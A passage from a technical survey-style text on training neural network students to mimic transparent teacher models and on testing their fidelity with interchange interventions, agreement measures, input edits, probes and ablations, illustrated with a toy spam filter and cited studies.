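Swapping unit 1 shows the problem when the base is "only the second true" and the source is "only the first true". The teacher then outputs "true" because both variables are true, but the student outputs "false" because its total is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95. Two other swaps of unit 1 fail because they bring the total to exactly 1, which still isn't enough, and unit 2 has three failures of the same kind. Each unit has 16 ordered pairs, so 26 of the 32 swaps succeed, an interchange accuracy of 81.25%.

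One training update on the failed swap fixes all six. It raises each unit's response to its own input by about 0.05, lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.95 and slightly increases the weight on both units. The lowest total that should count as "true" is now about 1.08, and interchange accuracy is 100%. The extras of 0.05 are still there, but no answer depends on them any more. So perfect accuracy doesn't require perfectly clean states, and the loss here is still above zero.

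### Digits that point to other digits

In a larger experiment, each image shows four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer, with 0 to 3 pointing to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The teacher is a program that identifies the four digits and follows the pointer. The student is ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with a quarter of an early layer assigned to each digit.

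The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, and they leave out other digits in the two bottom positions. The test requires the student to read digits in positions where it has never seen them. Geiger and colleagues compared interchange training against side heads, which predict each digit from its quarter of the layer, and against input augmentation, which pastes a quarter of one image into another and labels the result with the teacher's answer. All the students got more than 99% of the training images right. The table shows the other results in percent.

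| Training | Correct answers, test | Interchange accuracy, training data | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Side heads | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Input augmentation | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange training | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| Interchange training and side heads | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| Interchange training, same position only | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

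Most of the large gain from supervising the states comes from the extra knowledge that all four variables are of the same type. The successful students trained on typed swaps, which rely on this fact. A typed swap can take the state for a 1 from the top left and put it in the top right, where the training images never have a 1. When swaps stayed within one position (last row), interchange training failed the test as badly as the side heads, which supervised the attributes. The side heads could not learn that the positions are interchangeable, because each was a separate classifier for its own position. Input augmentation, which also moves digits between positions, produces most of the gain too.

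The results on training data are better evidence about the states themselves. Side heads, which don't reward the student for using the attributes, hardly changed how well the states controlled the answer, raising interchange accuracy from 88.80% to 89.35%. Interchange training within positions raised it to 99.47%.

*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied typed swaps to spelling. The models read text in chunks of several letters, and the swaps were used to train them to represent the individual letters.

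### Right answers from the wrong place

Augmentation did well on the digits partly because an image classifier keeps each part of the image in the matching part of its early layers, so swapping pixels is much like swapping internal states. A language model mixes each word with its neighbours from the start, so swapping words can have a different effect from swapping states.

Geiger and colleagues tested this on pairs of sentences, using BERT, a language model from 2018, as the student. BERT had to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The teacher first computes the relation between the two verb phrases (for example, "happily eats some stale bread" implies "eats some bread"), then uses it to compare the whole sentences. The researchers assigned this relation to BERT's internal state above the first sentence's verb.

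When trained with augmentation, which replaced the verb phrase of one example with that of another, BERT answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy. It gave all the teacher's answers without following the teacher's steps in the assigned place. It may still have computed the relation somewhere else, since low accuracy in one place doesn't rule that out. With interchange training, both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy were close to 100%, provided that the assigned state was in the seventh layer or later (layer 6, counting from 0).

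Interchange training was less successful on a navigation task. The student read a command such as "walk to the yellow square" and had to produce a route through a grid. The teacher identified the target's size, colour and shape, found it and calculated its distance in each direction. The table shows the percentage of routes that were exactly right on four kinds of example missing from the training data.

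| Training | New colour and shape | New size and shape | New direction | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Side heads | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Interchange training | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

Side heads matched interchange training on new colours, and combining the two worked best throughout. Even with both, interchange accuracy was only 12% for new directions and 8% for longer routes. The teacher's program handles these cases easily, but the low accuracy means it is a poor guide to what the student does with them.

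### States that belong to no variable

Interchange training swaps only the states that someone has assigned to a variable. The rest of the network is free to do other things, some of which may affect the answer.

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that should compute 3x + 2. One component holds 3x, as the teacher requires, two unassigned components hold x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three plus 2. The two extra components cancel on every input, even when a swap changes the assigned component, so interchange accuracy is 100%. But if one of the extra components takes its value from another input, the output is wrong. Explaining this network with the teacher's formula would therefore leave out two components that can change the output.

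Their strict version of interchange training adds a second kind of swap. It replaces the state of an unassigned component with its state on another input and trains the network to give the original answer anyway:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, N(b, s, U)),

where U is an unassigned component and y_b is the correct answer for the base. The full training loss combines this term with the ordinary interchange loss and a loss on unswapped inputs.

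Gupta and colleagues used the method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers whose algorithms are known in advance. Researchers use it to test whether their tools for finding algorithms inside networks give the right result. Most of the teachers are short programs that a tool called Tracr translated into transformer weights. A translated network follows its program by construction, but most of its weights are zero, unlike those of an ordinary trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new network from random weights to follow each translated one. This amounts to reverse distillation in which the student learns the teacher's mechanism as well as its outputs.

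The 16 main networks were trained until ordinary interchange accuracy and strict accuracy both reached 100% on validation data. Comparison networks trained without the strictness term also reached 100% ordinary interchange accuracy, but components outside the program often affected their answers. Those components had little effect in the strict networks. The weights of a strict network were distributed much like those of an ordinary one.

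One check went less well. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's state with its average, only the components assigned to the program affected the output, but when they replaced it with zeros, others did too. This may be because the strictness term allows an unassigned component to add a constant to the output, which zeroing would remove. The researchers accept that the networks might not follow their programs entirely, but note that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

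The strict networks are good evidence that a trained network can learn to follow a transparent teacher's steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same method to put one program into networks with two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 numbers per token. But each of these networks runs only one small program, and people can't interpret the networks without the list of which component does what. Gupta and colleagues found signs that automatic tools are worse at finding the program in a strict network than in a translated one.

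The method also fails often. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs. On held-out inputs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their source program's behavior. Another program didn't compile within the time limit, which left eight networks. One network in the original collection also turned out to be defective. Better tuning might fix some of the failures, since Gupta and colleagues had adjusted the weight of the strictness term for each task, between 0.4 and 10. Still, most of the new networks didn't even learn to give their program's answers, although they were small and had a complete program as their teacher.

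### States that no input produces

The failed swap in the AND network gave its units the values 0.45 and 0.50, a combination that none of the four inputs produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly produce such unnatural states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc. If a swap takes the horizontal coordinate from a point at the right-hand edge and the vertical coordinate from a point at the top, the result lies outside the disc. The same happens with nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in real networks with all three of the common intervention methods they tried.

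Some of these states are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. Others can activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and the network might then produce the answer the teacher predicts through those pathways. Interchange training could make this more likely because it directly rewards the right answer in unnatural states. Grant and colleagues suggest adding a loss term that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate.

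Swaps should produce fewer unfamiliar states in a student that keeps each attribute in its own block and has seen every combination of attributes, because its states then cover nearly every combination of block values. If links and unknown senders always occur together, swapping just one of them produces a state unlike any the student has encountered, yet these are also the swaps from which the student could learn the most.

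### A simulator of the body as the teacher

Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, tried interchange training on a more realistic problem, predicting blood sugar after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their teacher was a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for some preclinical trials. It uses 13 equations to track quantities such as the sugar in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. The student had 13 small modules, one for each quantity, connected in the same order as the equations.

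Esponera and Cinà had to change the simulator before it could serve as a teacher. It works through time in small steps, while the student predicts the final value in a single step, so the researchers compressed the time steps into one. This left two pairs of quantities in which each quantity depended on the other, and they deleted terms from the equations to remove these circular dependencies.

With this simplified teacher, interchange training gave lower average errors than ordinary training at all four prediction times, from 30 to 120 minutes after the meal. But the ranges over ten training runs overlapped, and the researchers considered the sample too small for a significance test. With the original equations, none of the four student designs they tried improved on every measure at every prediction time.

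The loss never reached zero, but it has a separate part for each module, which shows where the student departs from its teacher. The losses were highest in the modules for sugar in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin, which an overall accuracy score would have hidden. A low loss is not evidence that the teacher is right, though. Esponera and Cinà point out that if the teacher's equations are wrong, the student will learn the wrong equations.

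### When the teacher is another network

The teacher can also be a trained network instead of a hand-written program. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) used a large language model as the teacher and trained a smaller one to respond to swaps of internal states as the teacher did. The student did better on several standard language tasks than it did with ordinary distillation. But the teacher's internal states had no specified meanings to pass on to the student.

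*Circuit Distillation* starts from a partly understood teacher. Earlier research had identified which attention heads (components that move information from one word to another) in Llama models keep track of objects, such as which item is in which box. The teacher has 8 billion parameters, and the students have 1 billion and 3 billion. The researchers disabled each head, measured how much accuracy fell, and paired student and teacher heads whose removal reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

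The training loss rewards paired heads for similar activations, without using swaps. If the teacher's head represents two inputs similarly, the student's should too. On the box task, the larger student's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.82, compared with 0.78 for ordinary distillation and 0.85 for the teacher. With randomly paired heads, accuracy was 0.63, so the pairing matters. On questions about what a character in a story believes, the advantage over ordinary distillation was smaller, 0.65 against 0.63.

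Similar activations don't prove that the student uses its heads as the teacher does, so the researchers checked this on the smaller student.

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | With matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between paired heads' effects on the answer | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

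Similarity had to rise because the loss rewards it directly. The last row, which comes from interventions on individual heads, is more informative. It shows that the heads that matter most in the teacher tend to be paired with heads that matter in the student, though a correlation of 0.55 leaves plenty of room for differences. The method also requires a student that can already partly do the task, since a head that contributes nothing can't be paired by its effect.

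### Teaching the spam filter's addition

The spam filter is a much easier teacher to write down than a body or a language model, but swapping its attributes doesn't teach the student to add. Suppose a student stores the link, the sender and money cleanly in their three blocks, then looks up the answer in a table with eight entries. When a swap changes the money block, the student reads the teacher's answer for the new combination from the table, so its interchange accuracy is 100%. Any rule that gives the same eight answers from the three attributes satisfies the causal model.

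Typed swaps could teach the student the addition. The causal model would then need a variable for each attribute's log-odds contribution, which is 2.77 for a link, 3.04 for an unknown sender and 2.60 for money, or 0 if the attribute is absent. The model adds these to −5.53. Because the contributions share a scale, a swap can copy the link's state into the sender's block. For an email with only a link, the teacher's total then becomes −5.53 + 2.77 + 2.77 = 0.01, a probability of about 0.50. No real email produces this total, so the student's table has no entry for it. The student could extend its table to all 64 combinations that such swaps can create, but addition is a simpler way to get them right. The strictness term would also have to cover the rest of the network, so that no other component adds further evidence.

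This training needs the attributes of both emails in every pair, because the teacher can't compute its answer to a swap without them. The labelling effort is the same as for side heads, but it yields far more training examples, since 5,000 labelled emails make 25 million ordered pairs for each attribute. Many pairs are uninformative because the swap doesn't change the teacher's answer. In the invented mailbox, a fifth of emails mention money, so swapping the money state changes the answer for only about a third of random pairs. For an attribute found in 1% of emails, the share would be about 2%. In the language experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a million pairs and aimed for about half of the swaps to change the answer. On the navigation task, they found that how they formed the pairs affected the results, but they left the reasons to future work.

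Someone also has to decide where in the student each attribute belongs, and there is no general rule. BERT did worse when the assigned state was in the first few layers. With the digits, places near the output didn't work, and each digit's state had to be directly above that digit in the image. A poor choice of place can make a workable teacher look unlearnable. But choosing the place before training avoids a problem with searching for it afterwards, when a free choice can make the interchange test too easy to pass.

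## Checking the student from outside: agreement, edited inputs and human prediction

An interchange test requires access to the student's internal states and a guess about where they represent each attribute. Other checks use only inputs and answers. The weakest compares the student's answers with the teacher's on new inputs. Stricter checks change one attribute of an input, or two together, and compare how much the student's and teacher's answers change.

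### Agreement on new inputs

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measure fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs for which teacher and student favour the same class. Predictive KL compares all the probabilities:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ) log[pⱼ(xᵢ) / qⱼ(xᵢ)],

where pⱼ(xᵢ) is the teacher's probability of class j for input xᵢ and qⱼ(xᵢ) is the student's. It is zero only if the two give identical probabilities on every input. Suppose the spam teacher gives an email 0.077 and the student gives it 0.289. Both label it "not spam", so they agree, but the email adds 0.14 to the sum.

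Agreement can be high even if the student learned nothing from this particular teacher. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The two better models must agree on at least 70% of inputs, while the worst and the best can agree on at most 60%. The researchers therefore train a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. Only agreement above that rate is evidence that the first student imitated its teacher.

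On handwritten digits, a small network agreed with a teacher of the same design over 99% of the time. On photographs from 100 classes, a larger student with exactly the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it less than 80% of the time, even when trained on extra synthetic images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best training method reached 86% agreement, but students of an unrelated teacher often matched the ensemble nearly as well as its own students did.

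The students had enough capacity, since a network can always represent a copy of itself, and more data helped only a little. The main problem was that training didn't find that copy. After 5,000 passes through its training images, at least ten times the usual number, one student still disagreed with its teacher on 17% of them. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training settled on a poor imitation when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the blend, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

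A simple teacher does not guarantee a close copy. The clinical network's ranking of patients had a correlation of only 0.897 with its linear teacher's, even though a weighted sum of attributes should be easier to copy than a deep image classifier.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained over 4,000 models and added another control, a student trained on targets that give every class the same probability. Distilled students often resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did. Where the resemblance was clear, distillation often raised agreement on the teacher's mistakes more than on its correct answers.

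Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety problem, but shared mistakes are also useful evidence of copying. Two good models will agree on most correct answers, but they have much less reason to make the same errors. If the teacher is transparent, we can also work out its errors in advance. For example, the Naive Bayes filter that counts links twice gives 0.220 to an email that mentions money, comes from an unknown sender and has no link, when the right answer is 0.529. A student that also gives about 0.220 has probably learned it from the teacher.

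A student's accuracy doesn't measure its fidelity to the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that students gained more accuracy when they agreed more with their teachers, though agreement never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a student that matches the teacher's headline score has kept the capabilities behind it. For students that write text, the unit of comparison also matters. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses because agreement on the next word is only a local measure.

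Agreement is more informative on data that differ from the training data. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background revealed the kind of bird during training. The teacher had learned to rely on the bird itself. The students were then tested on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. With ordinary distillation, students of four different designs agreed with the teacher on only 55% to 59% of these pictures, when guessing would give 50%. They named the right kind of bird only 20% to 28% of the time, so they were mostly following the background. With two classes, these figures imply that the teacher was also right on at most 65% of the pictures.

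### Editing one attribute

An additive teacher makes an exact prediction about edits. If f is the log-odds of spam, then for every email

f(email with a link) − f(same email without the link) = 2.77.

An experimenter can edit a few hundred emails and measure the mean and spread of the changes in the student's log-odds. A mean far from 2.77 indicates that the student gives links the wrong weight. If the changes vary widely, the effect of a link depends on what else is in the email. Subtracting the log-odds before the edit from the log-odds after it also cancels any constant in them, such as the one that class weighting added in the clinical study. Predictive KL would count that constant as an error on every patient.

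In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues define transfer as successful if the student and teacher give the same outputs when the experimenter changes the hidden factors behind the data. In one of their tasks, the right answer depends on whether a certain group of digits in a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. The teacher learned this rule, but in some of the student's training data, a smaller group of digits gave the same answer more easily. The more often this shortcut worked, the longer the student took to learn the teacher's rule, and when it always worked, the student never learned the rule.

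The toy spam filter's student had the same kind of failure. It ignored urgent wording because that wording always came with a link, and this correlation hid the failure. Deleting only the urgent wording exposes it, since the teacher's log-odds fall by 1 and the student's stay the same.

Wu and colleagues could change one factor at a time because they generated the data themselves. Real emails are harder to edit this way. Deleting the sentence "Claim your $5,000 today" removes the mention of money, but it also shortens the email and makes it less urgent. Replacing "$5,000" with "parcel" has fewer side effects. The sender is even easier to change because it has its own field. People who don't know the purpose of an edit can tag the new version, and the experimenter can discard any email in which a second attribute has changed.

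Sham edits change the text but none of the teacher's attributes, such as replacing one link with another or $5,000 with $6,000. The teacher's answer stays the same, so any change in the student's answer comes from something other than those attributes. It also helps to test both adding links to emails that lack them and removing existing ones, since a student may react to the awkwardness of inserted text rather than to the link itself.

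In photographs, an experimenter can cut out a bird and paste it onto a new type of background. For the sham edit, the experimenter pastes the bird onto a different background of the original type. Changing the stripes on a wing is riskier because an image generator may also alter the beak or the lighting, and people may not notice a difference that affects the network.

Training can include very small edits to the inputs. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) trains the student to match the teacher's derivatives, which measure how fast its output changes with each input, and shows that this is equivalent to distilling with noise added to the inputs. In the digit-string task, adding a derivative penalty helped students learn the teacher's rule faster. But the method requires both models to take the same input. If the teacher takes tags and the student takes pixels, the teacher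 has no derivative with respect to a pixel, so the student must learn from edits to whole attributes.

### Testing whether the effects add up

A student can pass the edit test on one set of emails and fail it on another. The table gives the log-odds for four emails from an unknown sender, with probabilities in brackets.

| Email | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Link and money | 2.890 (0.947) | 2.890 (0.947) |
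| Link only | 0.288 (0.571) | 0.288 (0.571) |
| Money only | 0.118 (0.529) | 0.118 (0.529) |
| Neither | −2.485 (0.077) | −0.900 (0.289) |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the student gives the teacher's label every time. To test whether the two attributes simply add up, write f(1,0) for the log-odds with a link and no money, and so on, and calculate the interaction:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

For the teacher this is 2.890 − 0.288 − 0.118 − 2.485, which is zero up to rounding. For the student it is 1.58.

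In the student, a link adds 2.77 when the email mentions money and 1.19 when it doesn't, and the interaction is the difference between the two. Going by the teacher's weights, removing the link from a link-only email should divide the odds of spam by 16, but in the student it divides them by only 3.3. Editing only emails that mention money would have missed this discrepancy, because in those emails the link's effect matches the teacher's weight exactly.

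Average fidelity can miss this too. If 1% of the test emails are of the "neither" type and the student matches the teacher exactly on the rest, predictive KL is 0.0014.

The test has to use log-odds. In probabilities, the teacher's own sum is 0.947 − 0.571 − 0.529 + 0.077 = −0.076, which would wrongly suggest that its attributes interact.

Thirty attributes make 435 pairs, and each pair may behave differently depending on the other 28 attributes. A quicker check is to fit an additive model to the student's log-odds and measure how much it fails to explain. When Tan and colleagues fitted sums of curves to ordinary neural networks, the typical error in the log-odds was 0.14 on a set of credit data but 1.75 on the Magic dataset, so the second network's behaviour was far from additive.

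The fitted weights can mislead, because an additive model absorbs part of any interaction. For the four emails above, the best fit assigns a weight of 1.98 to a link and 1.81 to money, and it misses each of the student's answers by 0.40. A link doesn't add 1.98 in any of these emails. The errors are a better sign of the problem than the weights.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, extend the same sum to larger groups of words. The interaction of a set S is

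I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in each set, and v(T) is the model's log-odds for the correct text when it sees only the words in T. For each model, they listed the strongest 10% of interactions. Before distillation, a small GPT-2 model had 20% of its list in common with its teacher. Afterwards the figure was between 23% and 27%, depending on the method. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model it rose from 21% to between 22% and 32%. Two random lists would share 10%, so even the best student combined words in largely different ways from its teacher.

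These teachers were large networks with complicated interactions, so the results don't show how well a student would copy simple addition. Words are also the wrong unit for testing an additive spam filter, because a student has to combine "million" with "dollars" to recognise a mention of money. That is an interaction between words, even if the filter only adds up the attributes.

A student that passes all these tests responds to the attributes as the teacher does, at least in the cases tested, but a lookup table of the teacher's answers would also pass the tests.

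### Can people predict the student's answers?

If a student can be interpreted through its teacher, someone with the teacher's weights should be able to predict what the student will do. The largest recent study of people working with attribute-based models addresses the related question of whether the attributes help people reach the right answer themselves.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, analysed results from 705 people. Some distinguished fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, and others distinguished two species of sparrow. The model for each task detected six attributes, such as time pressure or a striped chest, and combined them by logistic regression. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. The table shows how often people were right.

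| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the attributes | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with attributes people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. The attributes mattered more when the email model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. With the sparrows, people who changed at least one attribute during the study reached 86%, significantly better than those who saw only the answer. But about a third of the people who could change attributes never did, and those who did may simply have been more careful.

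People were also better at spotting wrong attributes in birds than in emails, which matters because a teacher's weights are of little use to someone who can't tell which attributes are present. People changed 33% of the wrongly detected bird attributes and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where an attribute such as time pressure is partly a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong attributes and 9% of the correct ones.

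None of this measures whether people can predict the model's outputs. A person can do well on the task by ignoring the model, or can predict all its answers and still trust it when it is wrong. Bogani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attribute-based explanations helped people predict a model's outputs, but those studies didn't concern students distilled from a transparent teacher.

For such a student, the experimenter could give people the teacher's weights and an email's attributes, then ask what probability the student will give. Anyone who adds correctly will give the teacher's answer, so the experimenter can calculate in advance how well people could predict the student from the weights. Testing people then shows how much accuracy they lose through slips and misread attributes, and whether the list is too long to use. Bogani and colleagues used only six attributes to limit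 the mental effort, whereas the clinical teacher for surgery had 2,000.

The questions need to be about probabilities or changes, because a person with the teacher's weights would predict all the student's labels correctly on the four emails in the earlier table. If asked for the probability after the link is removed from the link-only email, that person would say 7.7%, while the student gives 28.9%. A second group without the weights is also needed, because people who know what spam looks like can guess most of a good filter's answers.

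### Do explanations carry over?

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer. Ordinary distillation passes on some of what these heatmaps show. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* reports that students can inherit their teachers' way of locating objects and can be fooled by the same manipulated images.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues made the match part of the training. Their loss is

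L = L_distillation + λ(1 − sim(E_teacher, E_student)),

where each E is a heatmap for the class that the teacher predicts, and sim is their cosine similarity. With 50 training images per class, agreement on a 1,000-class task rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full training set it rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. On the birds with swapped backgrounds, agreement for the four student designs rose to between 64% and 69%, so the heatmaps helped most where the data didn't show which features the teacher used.

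The explanations also became more alike. One teacher had learned to keep its heatmaps on the object, with 75.7% of the heatmap inside the box that people had drawn around it. The figure was 60.1% for a student trained by ordinary distillation and 71.1% for one also trained to match the teacher's heatmaps. This is weaker evidence than the improved agreement on swapped backgrounds, because the loss directly rewards similar heatmaps but not that agreement. Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, also train the student on explanations, in this case for groups of features, and report better students than with predictions alone.

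A small recent study, *Transferring Visual Explanations* (Czufarow and Babin, 2026), is less encouraging about distillation without such a term. Czufarow and Babin tried five settings for one pair of networks. Coarse heatmaps sometimes improved slightly, but on one measure of detailed heatmaps the student was at least 8% worse than an undistilled network in every setting. However, they scored the heatmaps against the outlines of objects, not against the teacher's heatmaps, so a student that faithfully copied a teacher's reliance on areas outside the object would score badly.

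*Proto2Proto* (Keswani, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) is the closest parallel to reverse distillation because its teacher is designed to be readable. The teacher recognises a car by comparing patches of the photo with learned prototypes, such as a typical windscreen. The student also has prototypes, and Keswani and colleagues measured how closely they matched the teacher's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

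| Student's training | Prototype match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.14 | 80.0% |
| Matching the teacher's internal features | 0.15 | 81.5% |
| Matching the teacher's relations between images | 0.27 | 83.3% |
| Matching the teacher's prototypes and relevant patches | 0.72 | 84.0% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 1.00 | 85.3% |

The two best students differ by less than a percentage point in accuracy, but only one has prototypes much like the teacher's, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. Keswani and colleagues could measure this difference because the teacher and students all have prototypes that can be inspected, unlike an ordinary deep network.

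## Checking whether the student represents and uses the attributes

The student is an ordinary deep network with no labelled parts, so an experimenter has to search its activations for the teacher's attributes. If an attribute is found, the experimenter still has to test whether the student's answer depends on it.

### Reading an attribute with a probe

To test whether the spam student represents links, the experimenter runs the finished student on a few thousand tagged emails and records the numbers h in one of its layers. A probe is then trained to predict the link tag from h. A linear probe, the simplest kind, is a logistic regression with one weight in w for each number in h. In the invented mailbox, 32% of emails contain a link, so a probe that always predicts "no link" is right 68% of the time. Only accuracy above 68% on new emails is evidence that the layer carries information about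 links.

A side head is a probe that trains along with the student, so probing a student that already has one adds little. Probing is more useful for students trained only on answers. For example, Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs in students trained this way on the flight task.

A probe can compute an attribute itself instead of reading it from the student. For example, if a layer held only the student's final score, a flexible probe could still recover all three attributes, because the filter's eight combinations of attributes produce eight different scores, from −5.53 to 2.89. A linear probe could only choose a cut-off, and no cut-off separates the emails that mention money from the rest.

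Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their probes predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the representations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

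| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is barely better than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe reached 96.3% even when it read from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's basic word representations. An experimenter therefore needs to know how accurate the same probe is on an untrained student.

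For the spam student, we could create a control task by flipping a coin for each sender's address and labelling all the emails from that address with the result. If a probe learns these labels as well as it learns "unknown sender", it may be memorising addresses.

A simpler probe may miss an attribute that the student stores in a complicated way. On a harder grammar task, Hewitt and Liang got the best accuracy from the more complex probes, even after tuning them for selectivity. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for judging accuracy and complexity together, since a method that ignores the trade-off between them is easy to game.

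### Attributes the student doesn't need

A selective probe shows that an attribute is easy to read from a layer, but the student may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with this task because it never varied. They then probed the networks for tense, using both past and present sentences.

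The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for probes of networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar for the other two properties, whether the subject was singular and whether the object was singular. Across four network designs and all three properties, removing the need for a property never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than three points.

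Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations that the networks started with. In a separate comparison, networks that started with random word representations gave only 60% to 63% for tense, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks encoded a property even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

A student that starts as a pretrained language model probably already represents mentions of money, so the experimenter should probe it before distillation as well as after. It is also useful to probe a second student, distilled from a teacher that gives money a weight of zero. If the probe detects mentions of money equally well in both students, its accuracy is not evidence that either student uses them to detect spam.

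### Removing the attribute

To test for use, the experimenter can delete what the probe reads and let the student finish its calculation. For a linear probe, this means subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)]w.

w·h′ is now zero for every email, so the probe gives them all the same answer. If the student's answers are the same as before, they don't depend on this direction in this layer.

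With a Naive Bayes teacher, we can also calculate what the student's answer should become when an attribute is deleted, because the teacher handles an unknown attribute by leaving out its term. Take an email from an unknown sender that doesn't mention money. The teacher's probability is 0.571 with a link and 0.077 without one. If the link attribute is unknown, the odds are 0.25 × 3 × 4/9 = 0.33 and the probability is 0.25. A student that treats the deleted attribute as unknown should move to 0.25 from either starting point. With logistic regression, we can't calculate this value unless we also model how the attributes occur together.

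However, a value of zero along the direction may not mean "unknown" in the student. It might be the normal value for "no link", or a value the student never produces. Using the average value over many emails is usually safer, although the average can also be a value the student doesn't normally produce.

A large change in the answers doesn't prove that the student uses links, since the deleted direction may also carry information about unknown senders, or the deletion may disrupt later layers. Deleting random directions with equally large activations gives a baseline for general damage. A small change doesn't rule out that the student uses links, because it may keep a second copy of the attribute elsewhere. The experimenter can check for a second copy by training a new probe on the edited states and on later layers.

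### Injecting a different value

Injection is more informative because it tests the size and direction of the effect. The experimenter takes an email without a link and adds the average difference between the states of emails with and without one:

h′ = h + (mean of h with a link) − (mean of h without a link).

If the student uses the attribute as the teacher does, its log-odds should rise by 2.77.

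Correlated attributes can distort this test. Suppose 90% of emails with a link come from unknown senders, compared with 30% of emails without one. The average difference then includes the full effect of a link and 0.6 of the effect of an unknown sender. Even if the student stores the two attributes separately and adds them exactly as the teacher does, its output would rise by 2.77 + 0.6 × 3.04 = 4.59. Calculating the difference separately for known and unknown senders and averaging the two results solves the problem here. Interchange interventions copy a real email's state, so they don't need averages.

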